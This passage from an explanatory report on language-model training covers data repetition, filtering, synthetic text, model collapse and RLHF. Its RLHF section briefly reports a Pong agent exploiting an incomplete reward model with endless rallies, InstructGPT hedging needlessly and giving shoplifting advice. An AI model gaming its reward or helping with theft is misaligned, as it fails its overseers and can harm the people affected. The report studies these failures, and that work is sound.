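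The kind of text and the order of the repeats matter too. In those proportional runs, twelve passes gave better results than one on web text but worse results on computer code, probably because code is more repetitive to begin with. Repeating each chunk several times in a row was far worse than going through the whole collection and starting again. It raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a measure like log-perplexity that uses base-2 logarithms and divides by the text's length in bytes.

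### Stronger regularization

Regularization is any technique that limits how closely a model can fit its training data. The most common one in pretraining is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. A parameter stays large only if training keeps increasing it, and general patterns cause these increases more often than details of single passages do.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model trained on 200 million tokens could get with unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million parameters, even with the number of passes tuned. With weight decay about 30 times stronger, larger models consistently did better. Extrapolating the fitted curve to an infinitely large model gave a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best result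 with the usual settings.

They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions (ensembling). Each model learns somewhat different features of the data. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models gave a loss of 3.17. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss. The models they actually trained gained less. The best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text, and the best single model did as well as it would with 2.09 times as much.

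These gains take a great deal of compute. Training the single model for eight passes took 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND rule, about 1,100 times as much as a compute-optimal single pass over the same text. An ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every member must process each token. Kim's team reduced the compute needed at that stage by training one 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and kept 83% of the improvement.

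Another test used mathematical text, which is scarce and important to developers. The team continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of this text, repeated over several passes. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly more than the 39.2% of a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of repetition, because smaller training batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use them.

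Later results support the central finding. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Xu and colleagues combined strong weight decay with a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token from a copy of the text with some tokens hidden at random. Adding the second task lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million unique tokens. They estimate that the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, but it requires processing each batch twice.

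The same paper proposes a law for the best loss a model can reach on fixed text when compute is unlimited:

L = E + (A/N^r + B/U^(r/(1+a)))^(a/r)

This formula, called SoftQ, differs from the Chinchilla formula in that the penalties for model size and data interact, so extra parameters help little once text is the bottleneck. The constant r sets how sharp that bottleneck is. Xu and colleagues fitted both formulas to runs with up to 300 million unique tokens, then predicted the results at 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula.

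### When only one source is scarce

Developers rarely repeat everything equally. GPT-3's training included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but less than one over its web text. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes giving web documents with duplicates a weight of three to ten, depending on how many copies the developers found.

The most extensive study of such mixtures is *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* by Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026). It covers over 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. A typical run combined a small amount of German with unlimited English. Models did best on German when the German text was repeated as many as 15 to 20 times, far more than the four passes usually recommended when all the text repeats. The fresh English keeps changing the model's parameters in useful ways and acts as regularization.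 Larger models overfitted sooner, but their lowest loss on German was still below that of smaller models.

Repetition can be a poor substitute for a broader selection of text. When the scarce source was the top 1% of web pages by quality, the best loss after 30 billion tokens was 2.80. A selection from the top 10%, which needed less repetition, reached 2.33.

Repeating a small subset of the data many times can also damage a model's general performance. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hernandez and others, in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times caused significant harm. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) criticizes that study for training every model on 300 billion tokens regardless of size, which left the small models heavily overtrained and the large ones undertrained. But Chai and Xiong also found that replacing fresh text with repeats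 of the same kind never helped. The German result is compatible with this, because Sedova's team compared repeating German with adding more English, and measured the loss on German.

### Diffusion models

A standard language model always predicts from left to right, so every pass over a sentence gives it the same task. For a masked diffusion model, the algorithm hides a random fraction of the tokens in each training example and trains the model to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. With "I really like chocolate", one pass might hide "really" and "chocolate", and the next might hide "I" and "like". Each pass is a partly new task, which makes it harder for the model to succeed by memorizing.

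In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 left-to-right models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best left-to-right model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. Fitting the 2023 formula to both kinds of model gave an R* of around 500 for diffusion and 31 for left-to-right. The left-to-right value is twice the original estimate, so R* evidently depends on the experiment.

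Diffusion models learn more slowly, though. They train only on the hidden tokens, about half of the text on average, and have to learn many prediction tasks instead of one. When every token is new, they can need up to 16 times as much compute to match a left-to-right model. Prabhudesai's team estimated that the compute at which diffusion models overtake left-to-right models grows as the number of unique tokens to the power of 2.17. Their formula gives 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for 100 million tokens, about 16,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass, and 5 × 10³² FLOP for 100 trillion tokens, nearly a billion times what Chinchilla used. The crossover may come sooner on some kinds of text. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a crossover on 10 billion tokens of Python code after a 1.7-billion-parameter model had processed about 1.5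 trillion tokens. That is 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, far below the 10²⁴ the formula predicts, though the left-to-right model used the same settings as the diffusion model rather than settings tuned for it.

Weak regularization of the left-to-right models seems to explain most of diffusion's advantage. Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of model at 257 million parameters. With ordinary weight decay, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for the left-to-right model. With strong weight decay, the figures were 3.48 and 3.42, which is effectively a tie because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on the model's loss.

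Researchers disagree about what else contributes. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that a left-to-right model trained on randomly masked text matched a diffusion model almost exactly. Prabhudesai's team found that a different form of masking did not help, but that training on 16 different word orders brought a left-to-right model close to diffusion. In either case, a developer can get much of the benefit without switching to diffusion.

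### From small models to the frontier

The repetition count that works best for a small model can work badly for a larger one. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, trained models on mixtures in which 80% of the tokens came from a repeated 100-million-token source. For models with 520 million parameters, using the count that had worked best at 80 million would have raised the loss by 0.85 on medical papers and 2.49 on court opinions. They instead used the trend across three small sizes to choose three candidate counts, then tested those at full size. For both kinds of text, the candidates included the best of the seven counts tested.

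Another remedy is to shrink the scarce source in the small experiment so that it repeats as often as it will in the large run. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports that this gave a stable prediction of the best mixture for a model with 1.17 billion parameters, using about 6% of the final run's tokens.

Mixture-of-experts models may tolerate less repetition than ordinary models. Jha and colleagues compared the two types, matching the number of parameters used per token. Ordinary 80-million-parameter models could repeat text eight times with little harm. The mixture-of-experts models began to suffer at four repeats and had lost their usual advantage by 32. The damage depended on total parameters, not on the fraction active for each token. One likely reason is that the model settles early in training on which expert handles which tokens, so each expert keeps seeing the same small part of the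 text. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, restored the advantage. However, *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites a study in which mixture-of-experts models benefited from more passes than ordinary ones.

The estimated extra loss from repeating data depends heavily on whether we count all of a model's parameters or only the active ones. Suppose DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens had been four passes over 8.25 trillion. By Chai and Xiong's rule, the extra loss would be 0.0003 bits per byte using the 49 billion active parameters, and 0.011 using all 1.6 trillion. At four bytes per token, the second figure is about 0.03 in log-perplexity, roughly the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla under the corrected Chinchilla formula.

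Training frontier models on general web text for up to about four passes will probably remain worthwhile. Muennighoff's comparison used a fairly large model and 178 billion tokens, and the later work suggests that the ratio of text to parameters matters more than the size of either. The evidence for larger gains is much weaker. Kim's team used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens and Xu's at most 400 million, whereas leading developers train on tens of trillions. Extrapolations to that scale differ widely. At 100 trillion unique tokens, Xu's curve gives a loss of 0.84 for an infinitely large model, while Kim's curves never fall below 1.89.

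Compute is also a constraint at that scale. A compute-optimal single pass over 100 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and using 1,100 times as much, as Kim's team did for their best single model, would take 3 × 10³⁰. For a billion tokens of specialist text, the same multiple comes to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3.

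## Can better selection or machine-written text make up for missing text?

Besides repeating text, developers who run short can select web pages more carefully or use a model to write more text. Selection makes each training token more useful but adds no text, and the estimate of a 300-trillion-token stock already assumes that developers discard most web pages. The supply of machine-written text has no such limit, but a model may learn little from it.

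### How developers select web text

Most large data sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The first step, extraction, separates a page's text from its menus, advertisements and layout code. Crude extraction often cuts off or garbles technical material. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used a text-only browser, which keeps the layout, to display pages containing code, then had a language model delete the clutter around the code. This produced 428 billion tokens.

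Developers then remove duplicates and filter what is left, first with simple rules and then usually with a classifier, a small program that scores each page for quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much text several common filters keep from a sample of a 240-trillion-token collection of Common Crawl pages.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
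|---|---|
| English pages only | 28.2% |
| No pages with heavy internal repetition | 45.3% |
| Only pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb (these rules and similar ones together) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

The choice of filter makes a large difference to small models. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained identical 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The models scored 8.8 out of 100 with pages that a classifier had rated lowest for educational value, 11.8 with pages it had rated highest, and 13.8 with DCLM. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites a similar comparison in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. They scored 53.2 with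 FineWeb-Edu (a selection of educational pages), 57.0 with DCLM, and 60.1 with Nvidia's own Nemotron-CC-HQ. Nvidia's set also includes machine-rewritten text, so its lead doesn't come from selection alone.

### Patel and Han's comparison of data and models

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast published an experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han on how much of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2025 came from better data. They chose one public model recipe (architecture, optimizer and settings) and one public data set for each year. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the data sets from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Ultra-FineWeb draws on the whole web and selects text with a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

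Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, and trained some of them at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different data sets are not comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or data set needed to reach the same score as the 2019 one. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain was 12.0-fold for data (1.51-fold a year) and 3.7-fold for models (1.24-fold a year).

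Changing both the recipe and the data set gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each data set explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the shortfall suggests that the gains overlap, or that they are smaller at the lower budgets where the newest combination matches the oldest.

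The experiment was also very small. Its largest compute budget was 1/59,000 of Chinchilla's, enough by Chinchilla's rule to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText is larger than that, so the experiment compared the quality of the data sets when text was hardly scarce. Patel and Han note that small models have little capacity to spare for poor text and so benefit most from filtering. In contrast, a small run can't show the main benefit of many model improvements, which is to keep very large runs stable or make long contexts practical.

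The choice of tests also affects the results. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because familiarity with ordinary English web prose raises scores on OLMES. The results are good evidence that selection contributed more than model design for small models on easy tests, but they provide little evidence about the relative contributions in frontier models.

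### When a filter leaves too little text

Strict filters discard so much text that a large training run has to repeat what remains, but strict filtering can still be worthwhile. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) reports that, when weight decay was adjusted for the repetition, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better results than one pass over RefinedWeb, a dataset about ten times larger that contains DCLM-Baseline.

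With far more compute, unfiltered text can become more useful than filtered text. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of it, tuning weight decay and the number of passes. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. Even adding twice as much text with each document's words shuffled lowered the loss of the 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion training tokens. Shuffled text still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

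The compute needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text rises quickly with the size of the collection. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens gives a threshold of about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the largest pretraining run Mohri and colleagues cite. A 10³⁰ FLOP run that made four passes over the collection would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Filtering will therefore remain useful for years, though the best filter probably becomes less strict as compute grows.

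Developers currently disagree about how strictly to filter web text. Nvidia sorted web text into quality tiers and trained Nemotron 3 Nano on the medium tier and everything above it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) also used web text that Nvidia had sorted this way, but dropped the medium tier and repeated the best one.

### Rewriting existing text

The most common kind of synthetic pretraining data is web text that a model has rewritten, for example as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. In an early test, *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly on rewritten text predicted a varied collection of documents better than one trained for twice as long on the original web text alone.

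Developers now generate training text on a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text, made for a 20-trillion-token mixture. If all of it went into the mixture, about 40% of the model's training text was synthetic. Rewriting is also cheap. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in about 14,700 processor-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $60,000 per trillion tokens, a tiny fraction of what it would cost to pay people to write as much.

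*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison, covering more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on ordinary web text. Models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%. However, the ordinary text was unfiltered, and rewriting a page also removes clutter, so a good filter might have produced part of the gain. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) started from text Nvidia had already filtered and found almost no difference. After 10 billion tokens of midtraining, the average score was 44.0% with real text, 44.1% with rewritten text and 43.9% with a mixture.

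The format of the rewritten text matters a lot. When Niklaus's team mixed equal amounts of rewritten and high-quality web text, rewriting pages as mathematical word problems gave a score of 15.3 and as tables with a question gave 14.8, compared with 13.8 for DCLM. Part of the gain comes from making the training text look more like the tests. In a later comparison, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.3 to 7.7.

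Rewriting can also recover pages that a filter would throw away. A mixture of high-quality text and rewritten low-quality pages scored 13.0, against 11.8 for high-quality text alone. Epoch AI's estimate of the supply of text excludes such pages, so rewriting them could provide text beyond that estimate.

It is less clear that rewriting can replace missing text for large models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a scaling law to models of 14 to 600 million parameters trained on a limited amount of text plus either repeats or paraphrases. It replaces the token count in the Chinchilla formula with

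D + ηD'

where D is the amount of original text, D' is the amount of repeated or paraphrased text, and η is the value of one such token compared with a fresh one. As D' grows, η falls, so the total benefit approaches a ceiling. That ceiling is lower for larger models and for models with more text per parameter. The table gives the ceiling implied by the fitted constants at 20 original tokens per parameter.

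| Model size | Most that paraphrases can add | Most that repeats can add |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 18 × the original text | 11 × |
| 600 million | 0.7 × | 4 × |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 0.03 × | 1.5 × |

Benchmark results are more favourable. Niklaus's team found gains of about 5 points at every model size they tested, up to 6.2 billion parameters. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, the company that made Trinity's data, reports that its rewritten text beat Nvidia's synthetic data by 2.6 points at 8 billion parameters. These results are compatible with those of Qin's team, who measured how well models predict ordinary documents when text is scarce, because the benchmark studies mostly measured how well models answer questions when text is not scarce. Rewriting seems to be a good way to improve the form of training text, but there is little evidence that it can replace trillions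 of missing tokens.

### New text from a stronger model

A model can also write new documents instead of rewriting existing pages. Nvidia did this to create scientific reasoning data for Nemotron 3 Nano, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token. It gave passages from advanced scientific texts to a much larger Qwen3 model, which wrote a difficult question inspired by each passage. The same model then answered each question without seeing the passage. This produced 4.3 million worked answers, or 31.7 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 25 trillion in pretraining.

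Leading laboratories may do the same with models they never release. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a December 2024 report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had used an unreleased model, Claude 3.5 Opus, to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer that can transfer most of a large model's ability to a smaller one this way has less reason to sell access to the large model, which costs more to run.

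In controlled comparisons, newly generated text has done worse than rewritten text. Kang's team had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters from keywords and outlines. Training on these alone gave a clearly higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks gave a lower loss than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did not. A stronger generator might have written better textbooks, though Kang's team found that a 70-billion-parameter generator was no better at rewriting than one with 8 billion.

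Supporters of fully synthetic training have more encouraging results for small models. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a collection generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Even after post-training, a 600-million-parameter model trained on web text scored more than ten points below the version trained on SYNTH. But in tests by Niklaus's team, the 2025 release of SYNTH scored 10.0, well below DCLM's 13.8. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the disagreement. SYNTH is full of questions with worked reasoning, which helps a model that has to answer questions, while Niklaus's benchmarks mostly require a model to choose the most likely continuation.

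### Keeping only answers that pass a check

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A developer can have a model attempt many mathematics problems, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on those. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that synthetic data has worked well in mathematics and programming for this reason. Developers also build tasks with checkable answers for reinforcement learning.

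In pretraining, the checks are often weaker. For Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia had a model rewrite all the Python code in its training data, then checked every file for syntax errors and ran a program that rates code quality. Code can pass both checks and still compute the wrong result. Nvidia found that the rewriting improved the trained model's coding, but it gives no separate figure for the effect of the checks. Nvidia also had a language model screen web pages translated into English. This removed 10.6% of the tokens and slightly improved benchmark scores.

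Checking only the form of an answer may even be harmful. Niklaus's team compared word problems written by two models of the same size. Every sampled text from Qwen3 contained both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of those from SmolLM2 had a complete solution. Yet across four formats, SmolLM2's text gave an average score of 16.6, against 14.5 for Qwen3's. This is probably because Qwen3's text was less varied, with 7,619 of 10,000 texts beginning the same way. A filter for completeness would have removed more of SmolLM2's text, even though it was more useful. The comparison doesn't show what effect a check for correct answers would have had.

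### Model collapse

Synthetic data carries another risk if models keep learning from each other's output. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for this in 2023 and published their best-known study of it in 2024. In the simplest case, a first model trains on human text and writes a new data set. A second model trains only on that data set and writes one for a third, and so on. Each data set is a finite sample, so it leaves out some rare things by chance. The next model can't learn what is missing, so the losses accumulate.

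Training each model on text written by the previous one tends to remove rare phrases and make the surviving ones too common. Suppose a phrase occurs once in every thousand human sentences, and each model learns the frequencies in its data exactly, then writes a thousand sentences to train the next. The chance that the phrase is absent from the first machine-written set is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. Once absent, it never returns, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. If it survives ten rounds, it is on average about six times as common as in the human text.

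*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that this outcome depends on discarding the old data every time. Suppose each model learns the average length of a sentence from 100 sentences, and its estimate is typically off by one word. If every data set replaces the last, the random errors add up. After ten rounds the typical error is √10, or about 3.2 words, and it keeps growing without limit. In practice, people keep the human text and add machine-written text to it.

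If the old sentences stay, the second set makes up half of the data, the third a third, and so on, so each new error counts for less. The squared error is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The typical error stays below 1.3 words however many rounds follow, even though the share of human text falls towards zero. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a broad range of statistical models.

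*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* did not end the dispute. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that mixing in synthetic data generally makes a model worse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But one of its main comparisons fixes the total at 500 examples, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. One side also uses "collapse" to mean that errors keep growing, while the other uses it to mean that the model is worse than one trained on real data alone. *Position* (2025) argues that such differences have made the danger look more certain than it is. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that adding data rather than replacing it prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but constructs others that collapse anyway.

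Experiments with language models support a middle position. Kang's team saw no deterioration from rewritten text, even when it replaced web text, but mixtures with a large share of generated textbooks behaved roughly as the theory of collapse predicts. These experiments tested only one round of training on synthetic text, and models in practice already go through more. Qwen3's developers used synthetic text in pretraining, Nvidia used Qwen3 to rewrite web pages for its Nemotron collection, and most of the training text for *Motif 3* came from that collection. The human originals remain available at every step, and each rewritten text is based on one of them, so this practice is much closer to adding data than to replacing it.

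### Where new information comes from

Any knowledge of the world in a model's output comes from its prompt or its training, because random choices add none. When a model rewrites a page, most of the useful information comes from the page. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, a 6.2-billion-parameter model benefited from text rewritten by a 1-billion-parameter model, and generators with 12 or 27 billion parameters were hardly better or slightly worse. If the benefit had come mainly from the generator's own knowledge, the larger generators should have helped more. Rewriting can make a fact easier to learn by stating it in several ways, but it doesn't add facts, which fits the ceiling that Qin and colleagues found.

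A stronger model can pass on knowledge that a weaker model's training text lacked. This helps smaller models and developers who are behind, but the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. It can still work out consequences that no document states, for example by solving a new problem step by step. If its output isn't checked, its mistakes enter the training data along with its correct results.

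A reliable check adds information from outside the model. If one attempt in a hundred is correct, identifying it supplies log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* points out that this only works if the model sometimes succeeds, which is one reason developers still pay experts for worked examples. It also requires something to check against. A program can verify a proof or run code, but it can't tell whether an account of yesterday's election is true unless somebody has recorded what happened.

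## How did reinforcement learning from human feedback make chat models useful?

Training on more and better text makes a base model better at predicting text, but users want it to follow their instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference with examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories. When asked what a certain list does in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer.

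These are reasonable predictions. On the web, a writing exercise often appears in a list of writing exercises, and a question about code often comes from a test. Users can get better results by making a good answer the likely continuation, for example by starting the prompt with a few questions and good answers. But finding a prompt that works takes skill. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts for GPT-3.

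Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give responses that people prefer. It is useful where no program can check an answer but a person can tell which of two answers is better.

### From backflips to summaries

The method was first developed for games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write a good scoring rule. A good backflip, for example, is easy to recognize but hard to define in an equation. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the agent to get high scores from the reward model. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot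 could do backflips.

The paper also describes an early failure with Pong. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, because the reward model had captured only part of the goal. This led to endless rallies.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language models that summarized Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, 43% of the time. A model trained by imitation learns from bad summaries as well as good ones, and its loss penalizes an invented fact no more than an unexpected synonym.

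The feedback models improved partly by writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their scores by about 5 points, though people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. Stiennon's team did not test whether putting the same effort into better examples for the model to imitate would have worked as well.

### The InstructGPT method

Ouyang's team at OpenAI extended the method to instructions of all kinds and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and trained the models in three steps, using prompts from labellers and customers.

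The first step was to train GPT-3 by imitation. Labellers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the model to predict them token by token. Loss on held-out examples was lowest after one pass through the data, but people's ratings of the model kept improving with more passes, so the team used 16.

The second step was to train a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses from the models. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The reward model, with 6 billion parameters, takes a prompt and a response and produces a single score. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

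loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the response the labeller preferred, r_l is the score of the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference into a probability. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

One of the paper's prompts asks what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Suppose response A says that the pumpkin bursts, and response B says that the pumpkin is a magnet and pulls the cannonball in, which is roughly what GPT-3 wrote. The labeller prefers A. The scores here are invented. If the reward model starts by giving A 0.5 and B 1.0, it predicts only a 38% chance that the labeller prefers A, and the loss is 0.97. Once training has raised A's score to 1.5 and lowered B's to −0.5, the predicted chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13.

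The third step was reinforcement learning. The model from the first step wrote responses to about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring responses more likely. This took 256,000 responses, none of which a person had to rate. The team subtracted a penalty from each score for drifting away from the starting model:

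R = r − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives to response y after prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β was 0.02. If a response scores 1.5 and has become 20 times more likely, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 20 ≈ 0.06, and R is about 1.44. For a 50-token response with the same score, the penalty would cancel the score only if each token had become about 4.5 times more likely on average. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to the kinds of response the reward model was trained to score.

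ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was trained with the same method but different data. OpenAI (2022) explains that human trainers wrote conversations, playing both user and assistant, then ranked alternative replies from the model. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, the base model came from the GPT-3.5 series and finished training in early 2022.

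### A large gain for little compute

Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. Labellers who had not worked on the training data had similar preferences. On tasks such as summarizing, where a response should use only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

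The small model was not generally more capable than GPT-3. It scored 55% on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, while GPT-3 scored 78%. Labellers preferred the small model because it did what they asked. Some of the improvement came from the first training step, imitation, since labellers clearly preferred models trained with that step alone over GPT-3. Reinforcement learning improved the results further.

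Ouyang and colleagues give compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They give no figure for the reward model, so the table uses an upper limit from the 6ND rule, assuming nine responses to every prompt and 2,000 tokens for each prompt and response.

| Stage (175-billion-parameter model) | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% |
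| Imitation | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% |
| Reward model | under 0.3 | under 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | under 0.01% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6% |

The three steps together took less than 2% of the compute used for pretraining. This figure excludes the labellers' work, which was a substantial cost. Stiennon's team needed thousands of hours of labelling for summaries alone.

### What got worse

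RLHF made the model worse at some standard tests, which the researchers called an "alignment tax". They reduced this effect by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning step, and the released InstructGPT models include this change. The table shows results for models with 175 billion parameters and no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning | With pretraining text added |
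|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Some of these losses probably came from the format of the answers. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the final model scored 33.3 on DROP, close to GPT-3's 35.3. A stronger drift penalty could not replace pretraining text. In tests on the smallest model, even one 100 times the usual strength did not restore the scores.

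The instructions given to labellers also had side effects. InstructGPT answered the cannonball question by saying that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that the model hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility. During training, labellers had to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and the model gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. The preferences came from a small group of labellers, who agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

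### New ability or better access?

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes RLHF as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used too little compute and data to teach the model much. To test how little training would be enough, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, trained a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. People compared its responses to 300 prompts with other models' responses and judged LIMA's equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

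Zhou's team took this as support for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people.

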